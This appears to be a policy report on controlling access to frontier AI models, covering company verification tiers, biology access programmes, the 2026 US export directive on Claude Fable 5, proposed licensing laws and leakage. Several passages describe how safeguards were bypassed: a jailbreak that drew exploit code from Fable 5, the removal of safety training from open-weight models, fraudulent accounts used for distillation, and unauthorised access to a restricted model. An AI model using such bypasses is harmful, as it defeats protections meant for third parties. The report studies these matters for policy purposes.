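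A company's own attack team has to meet different conditions. The company must document its security programme, for example with a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Government teams face similar conditions but don't have to document a security programme. All applicants for this tier must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

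To get Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it could not do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government, but its published rules don't specify whether officials can veto one. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

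Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though criminals can evade this rule by hiding their intent.

Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without any retention, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence if an employee misuses the model.

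Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs further approval for each service in which it uses Claude for clients, and the clients usually see only finished reports or patches that the firm's staff have reviewed. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. These rules are meant to reduce leakage, since Anthropic has not assessed the extra people who get log-ins.

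Legitimate applicants can still be refused access. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic wrote in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

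OpenAI opened its scheme to individuals from the start. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI decided to check users' identity and other signs of trustworthiness because cybersecurity requests are often dual-use.

In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The company wanted objective criteria and automated checks, and cited "know your customer" rules as a model. Glasswing, by contrast, had about 50 hand-picked members at that point. But OpenAI initially limited its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations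 and researchers.

OpenAI launched its Daybreak cybersecurity initiative in May, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI counters Anthropic’s Mythos with Daybreak and three GPT-5.5 cyber models*. In August it introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gave approved users OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards. Red added models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

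OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a log-in or chaining exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue. With Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% shows how much depends on the model's own training. Blue removed the external safeguards, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly every request on this test. OpenAI roughly intended this result, because it chose requests more suitable for Red. The test measures how willing each model is to help and doesn't show whether OpenAI gave that help to the right people.

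By the end of November, Blue no longer loosened the safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and users needed Red instead. According to OpenAI, another model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a separate approval on top of Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. Even after approval, the looser safeguards don't apply until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch them on. This should reduce accidents, since approved engineers don't need the looser safeguards for most of their work.

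OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, security work and identity, but it publishes much less than Anthropic about which documents are sufficient. It also prohibits customers from passing Daybreak access on to others. Security firms that want to build the models into their own products can join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes. That programme could reach many more defenders, including small organisations that would never apply directly. But OpenAI may know less about who is using its models, and why, when people reach them through another company.

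Identity checks also don't limit what an AI agent can do after an approved user starts it. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that customers still need to control what the agent can reach inside their own networks (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

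### Google's Fairwind Program

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, which it planned to offer only to governments and trusted partners. It had not published its criteria for selecting them at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Google launched a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program, in September with a newer model. It had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of essential services and makers of widely used software (Flynn 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

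Google's published rules are stricter about what partners do than about how Google chooses them. Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, must track what each employee does, and may not share or sell access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells interested organisations to contact their Google Cloud representative, but doesn't say which documents they need or how long a decision takes.

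### General models for biology

OpenAI handles access to biology capabilities separately from access to cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier scheme that offered a less restricted service to a few institutions after a review of their biosafety and security. The company now has one access route for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research.

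For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and describe research that fits its institutional mission. The organisation may use the access only for the work in its approved application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genomes. To guard against insider threats, the terms also call for a named person to monitor use of the programme and channels for staff to report misconduct. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

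Unless the law prevents it, the customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party wins damages over use that broke the terms. This gives research organisations a financial reason to supervise their staff, but injured people gain no new right to compensation, and a small laboratory could not afford the damages from an epidemic.

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind as a preview to selected companies in April 2026. The first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September, OpenAI made it available worldwide to organisations that passed its review, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

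OpenAI also pays for some defenders' access. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is developing ways to spot dangerous DNA orders, among the first participants. If Fourth Eon succeeds, a model that might help someone design a harmful sequence would also help DNA companies recognize the order and refuse to make it.

Anthropic's access programme for biology is at an earlier stage. Its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields have to use its less powerful Opus models. The company is working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

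### Specialised biological models

Unlike chatbots, many biological AI tools predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. Their developers are often university groups that expect to publish everything. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, proposes rules for such tools. How strictly users are checked depends on how dangerous the tool is and whether they can download it.

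| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
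| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of dangerous pathogens and laboratory tests of their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above the lowest level, users need one step less proof to use a tool on the developer's server than to download it. A developer who hosts the tool still controls who can use it and can notice unusual queries, whereas someone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Hosting can also help honest users, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a large model themselves.

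Users might show that they are legitimate by giving an institutional email address or explaining their connection to a relevant group. They might also show a reason for access by joining a video call or pointing to their publications. For a specific project, the developer could look at grant documents and contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on the ones DNA companies make. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies often go further and ask for a biosafety officer's signature, which makes sense because they supply physical material, not just a design.

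Checks like these favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have few publications and no grant from a familiar funder. For this reason, several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to decide instead of an automated check. But a small university group may not have the staff to review requests for years after it publishes a tool. NTI planned to define the risk tiers more clearly and build a demonstration platform, according to Yassif, so the framework is still mostly a design.

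*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system in which research institutions vouch for their scientists. The paper argues that filters on requests and outputs work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. That is a good reason to check users, but institutions can be wrong about their own staff, as the anthrax case of 2001 suggests.

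### Prescriptions, licences and buyer checks

| Programme | Buyer check | User licence | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Identity or business registration | Credentials for the upper tiers, user limits, power to withdraw access | Close only where a system's owner approves each test |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity check | Approval for a tier and sometimes for a model | No equivalent |
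| OpenAI's biology access | Identity and affiliation | Approved research and insider controls | No outside professional approves each use |
| Google's Fairwind | Background check on the organisation | Access for security teams only | No equivalent |
| NTI's framework | Email address or identity document | Evidence of belonging to the scientific community | Close at level 4, where someone confirms the project |

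Most of these programmes are licences that begin with a buyer check. Defense Access for an individual is closest to a plain buyer check, while Red Team Access resembles a professional licence. Specialized Access is somewhat like the US rules on dangerous pathogens, because applicants need a legitimate purpose and strong security, and the government helps to review them.

None of these controls works like a prescription, in which an independent professional judges each use. The closest is the rule that a system's owner must approve each test attack on it. An unauthorised attack would harm the owner, so requiring the owner's consent protects outsiders better than a doctor's signature on an antibiotic prescription does. But Anthropic asks applicants only to confirm that these approvals happen.

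Unlike a driving-licence office, an AI company can also monitor every use. A classifier can block an approved user's request before any harm occurs, and the company can withdraw access the same day. However, the classifier can assess only the text, not the person who sent it.

In all the company programmes, the company that decides who gets access also sells the product. This conflict of interest is like that of the Mexican pharmacies that employed doctors next door. It is probably weaker here, because a disaster involving an approved customer could cost an AI company far more than it earns from one subscription. It could grow if competitors start to win customers by approving them faster.

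### Approvals, refusals and flaws found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published some figures on membership and on flaws found, but they do not appear to have said how many people applied, how many they rejected, or how many later lost access for misuse. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company reviews applications carefully or approves nearly everybody. Anthropic has said that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews, which suggests that many people apply but does not show how many are accepted.

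After an update in August, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic presented this as a large reduction in false alarms, which is plausible because the change mainly affected everyday health and educational questions. But the 85% figure counts all diverted queries, so it doesn't show how many of those still diverted are harmless or whether a larger number of dangerous queries now reach Fable 5.

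The defensive results are larger and easier to find. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious or critical. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. An unpatched flaw still endangers everyone who relies on the software, and there is no published count of how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed by then.

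OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. It also found two flaws, which an attacker could combine, in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Google issued a fix for these, while OpenAI was still working with others to repair the operating system flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project aims to help open-source maintainers with such repairs, and more than 30 projects had agreed to take part by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

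By April, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious or critical flaws. That figure is better evidence of protection than a count of discoveries, but the tool is separate from the permissive cyber models, so it is little evidence of whether restricting those models helped. Testing that would require comparing similar organisations with and without special access, to see how quickly they fixed their software and how often attackers broke into their systems. None of the companies has published such a comparison.

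## What have governments done to decide who gets access?

American AI companies largely chose their own users until June 2026, when the Trump administration intervened twice. It barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to a small group of customers. Congress had passed no law on who may use an AI model, and senators were still negotiating one that autumn. China has for years required many AI users to prove who they are.

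### The executive order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws could help malicious hackers. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive had "got everyone really worried" but conceded that the warning had some truth. In May, large AI companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that officials were not blocking any releases at the time.

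Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to require companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

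The 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that, though news reports described a review of up to 30 days before public release.

The order was also meant to give some defenders more access. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

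### Foreign nationals lose access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

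The department used export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". This made the directive a kind of user licence, since an exporter would have needed the department's permission to give a foreign national access. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. The ban as written, which Anthropic was unable to apply, would have blocked a French hospital's security staff but not an American extortionist.

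### Was the danger specific to Fable 5?

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. The company later learned that the concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

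Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a product because of one narrow bypass, the release of new frontier models would essentially stop.

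Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached a similar conclusion. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the directive had a factual basis.

The best argument for the government is that the two models were the same underneath, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public. A small hole in those safeguards might indicate larger ones. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Showing that weaker models could produce the results the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 doesn't settle how close anyone was to finding a universal jailbreak.

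Still, nobody had found one by the end of June, after thousands of hours of testing by the company, outside firms and the US and British governments. The Commerce Department may have had stronger evidence than the Amazon report, but it hasn't published any. On the public evidence, Stamos was probably right. Withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could get nearly the same help from another model, and it took a useful tool away from people who repair software.

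### OpenAI's limited launch and the end of the ban

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had to approve each one, but OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with the government and was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the customers, and said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It also said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold.

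Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense as an access control, because the government could check a short list of organisations but not Fable 5's millions of users. Critics objected to the lack of rules for drawing up such lists. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said political appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

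The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's assessment of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

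By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also wrongly flagged more requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the June dispute, or at least made the government explain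 which criterion worried it.

### A framework that the public can't read

The administration finished designing the voluntary framework on schedule in early August but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the framework, and that the public still doesn't know who the trusted partners are.

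A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan points out that the big companies have read the rules, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that it was unclear which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

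It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to look harmless on it. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners. Someone who wants a gun permit in Maryland or a licence for explosive chemicals in Germany can find out what the conditions are, but a hospital that wants early access to a covered model can't.

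Two think tanks with different politics say this system is effectively licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary system of approval before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the June directive showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. It warns that a president could secretly give new models to only one party's national committee before an election. It adds that the administration has a history of conflict with Anthropic, including a court fight over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, but accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

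The administration would need a law to impose a general licensing system. Just Security argues that the executive order cites no authority for one and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to create one without a plausible legal basis. Export controls have such a basis, and the directive took effect the same day. A developer can therefore lawfully decline to join the voluntary framework, but it has good reason to join.

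In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The pact covers how companies monitor their models and doesn't address how they choose users.

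### Bills before Congress

The proposals before Congress mostly concern approving products rather than controlling who may use them. The most important is a Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating. Its reported terms come from unnamed Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters, and the senators had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft on 14 September.

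The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing.

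The draft would also override state AI laws, though it isn't clear which ones. A federal duty limited to catastrophes would do little for somebody shown in a deepfake, so if Congress also removed state protections against ordinary harms, some victims could end up with less protection than they have now.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes how the bill would work. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess a company and its frontier models. An evaluator who found that a model could cause a catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether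 to stop the release.

The bill defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot mocks the threshold for implying that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage aren't a problem. This is a little unfair, because the judge would assess what a model might do, and no forecast is precise enough to separate 49 deaths from 51.

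A more serious objection is that the threshold excludes harm that adds up across many small cases. The AI-related frauds in the FBI's report for 2025 cost nearly $1 billion in total, but they were thousands of separate cases, and most were probably not cyberattacks. The Tumbler Ridge shooting also falls below the threshold, even if ChatGPT contributed to it. The bill would leave these victims to rely on other laws.

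The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, unlike drug approval. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a model is dangerous, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. If this had been the law in June, officials would have needed to show a judge evidence before taking Fable 5 offline. Anthropic has an interest in such a requirement. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as this didn't compromise the evaluators' independence, but evaluators might still hesitate to report a client who could hire someone else the next year.

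### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate frontier AI developers, but none of these laws requires users to have a licence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report concerns. Anthropic's draft bill takes much of its definition of a catastrophe from California's law. New York's RAISE Act gives developers similar duties and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

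These laws could lead a developer to check its users more carefully, since it has to explain publicly how it manages the risk of misuse. But the developer still decides whether to ask for an identity document, and a user it rejects has no public licensing authority to appeal to.

### Proposals to license models and users

*Certified Safe* (2024) is an early and detailed plan for approving models, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training any model using more than a set amount of computing power. The application would include a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities and proof of security against theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for using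 it and for monitoring it afterwards.

*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths since 2010 as evidence that approval works. That figure is out of date, since a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but flying is still very safe. The FAA also licenses pilots, but *Certified Safe* borrows mainly the rules for aircraft. A certified aircraft can still kill people on the ground if the wrong person flies it.

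The report lists five main difficulties. Developers might use a model internally without permission. Regulators would have to write a complete list of safety requirements and find experiments that reliably test them. The process could slow innovation, and computing power is a crude way to identify dangerous models. The 2026 executive order avoids this last problem by having models tested directly for hacking ability, but those tests would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

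In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) focus on users. They want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign each AI system to one of three tiers and set the conditions for access.

| Tier | Meant for | Who may use it | Can people download the model? | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Students and the general public | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes | None needed |
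| 2, Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Sometimes | Kept for identified users |
| 3, Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations with a legitimate purpose | No | Full logs that identify each user |

The institute would assess a system's capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system would normally fall into the highest tier indicated by any of these factors. For example, a fairly weak system that could acquire resources or create other agents by itself might belong in Tier 3. A developer couldn't keep a powerful model out of a higher tier by calling it educational.

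Toh and Jain's scheme would give control over access to somebody who doesn't sell the product, unlike the company programmes. But it restricts whole systems, whereas companies usually let the public use a powerful model and restrict particular tasks. Under the scheme, a leading chatbot would seem to belong in Tier 3, and hundreds of millions of people would lose access to it, including people who only want help with a letter. A regulator could limit this loss by treating a model with strong safeguards as a separate, lower-tier system, but it would then have to judge whether the safeguards work, which was the issue in dispute over Fable 5. Toh and Jain haven't tested their proposal, and they accept that it wouldn't eliminate misuse.

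*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford analysis by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues from before the events of 2026, examines what an agency would need to license AI. The agency would need standards that make sense across very different uses of AI, and enough expert staff to supervise licence holders and catch people operating without a licence. It would also have to keep licensing from protecting the largest companies from competition, since they can most easily afford to comply.

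Guha and colleagues suggest judging any AI rule by whether complying with it would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether anyone can comply. The June directive did badly on both tests because other models could already do what had worried the government, and Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

They also argue that controlling something other than the model may work better. If AI models are spreading faster than laboratories that can make pathogens, a government might prevent more harm by monitoring the laboratories and their suppliers. They support reporting systems for AI incidents and advise against creating a new AI super-agency.

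### Real names and export controls in China

Since January 2023, China's national rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, voices and video, have required companies to verify users' real identities before letting them publish content through the service. A company can do this with a mobile phone number, because phone companies have to check identity documents before selling one. A draft of China's separate rules for generative AI would have explicitly required all users to give their real identities. The government dropped that clause from the final version in 2023, but the older requirements remained in force.

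Some of the Chinese rules protect third parties more directly. A service that can edit faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their consent. If a provider of generative AI finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must act against that user, keep a record and report it to the authorities. American law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

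There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how much fraud or abuse these rules have prevented. Like other buyer checks, a real-name rule does little to stop first-time offenders. It can also help the government identify people who use AI to criticise it, so the rule may deter lawful speech as well as crime.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but a fraudster abroad could still use a Chinese chatbot without a licence. The draft would control the transfer of the technology and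 let foreigners keep using Chinese models, whereas in June the US government cut foreigners off from two models.

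## Do controls on AI access keep out the right people, and what do they cost others?

About five weeks after a June directive from the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the Chinese company Moonshot released a capable model, Kimi K3. Moonshot then published the weights, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, so people shut out by the directive could download a rival model instead.

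An access control protects third parties only if the people it is meant to keep out can't get around it or find something just as good elsewhere. It also keeps out some people who would have used the model well, which can also harm third parties. For example, a patient who has never used AI may wait longer for a drug because a chemist couldn't get help from the best model.

### Leakage

Some people get past access controls by opening accounts under false names. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Some of this traffic went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Closing a few accounts hardly affects a business that size. Closing an account may not stop a determined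 individual either, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account.

Some people get around access controls by using real customers' accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer keys to reach an OpenAI image generator on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, the group then sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. An identity check at sign-up can't prevent this, because the real customer has already passed it. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief with one set of stolen credentials could also run up more than $46,000 a day in charges to the customer.

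Restrictions on model access have also failed. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an outside supplier's systems. Only Anthropic's chosen partners were supposed to have access. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly wanted to try a new model, not attack anyone, but a criminal could have gained access the same way.

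An approved organisation can also let in the wrong person without knowing it. US prosecutors said in 2025 that North Korean workers had used stolen or false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. An AI developer that checks a company's registration and security certificates would not notice such an employee.

None of these figures is a leakage rate. To calculate one, a company would need to know how many of the people it meant to exclude got in, but it can count only those it caught. Leakage is probably much higher for a public model with millions of accounts than for an access tier limited to 25 users per organisation, but nobody has published figures that confirm this.

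A company that finds someone bypassing the protections on a model it hosts can at least close the account. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, which the developer could have detected and stopped. They also cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing, a change no developer can reverse.

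### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also use distillation to copy a capability it isn't allowed to use freely. It asks a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones, without needing the strong model's weights. The copy is usually weaker than the original and lacks the classifiers that run on the original developer's servers. It will refuse dangerous requests only if its new owner trains it to.

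On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The US government's science adviser has also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. But that defence doesn't cover using fraudulent accounts, which is deceptive whether or not distillation is legal.

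People who follow the Chinese companies disagree about how much copying has helped them. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement matters because better account checks would slow a company that depends on copying but not one that could do the same work itself.

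Kimi K3 doesn't fit either view well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls it "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why it is weak at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that safeguards stop the public American models from producing many exploits, so a company that trains on their answers gets few examples. If that's right, the safeguards on a model also limit models distilled from it, at least until somebody trains the missing skill separately.

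### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight model and count the time between the two releases.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched a Claude model released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.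 It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune them for the tests.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 performed significantly below the best models on both tests, though better than GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average ExploitBench score for the top US models.

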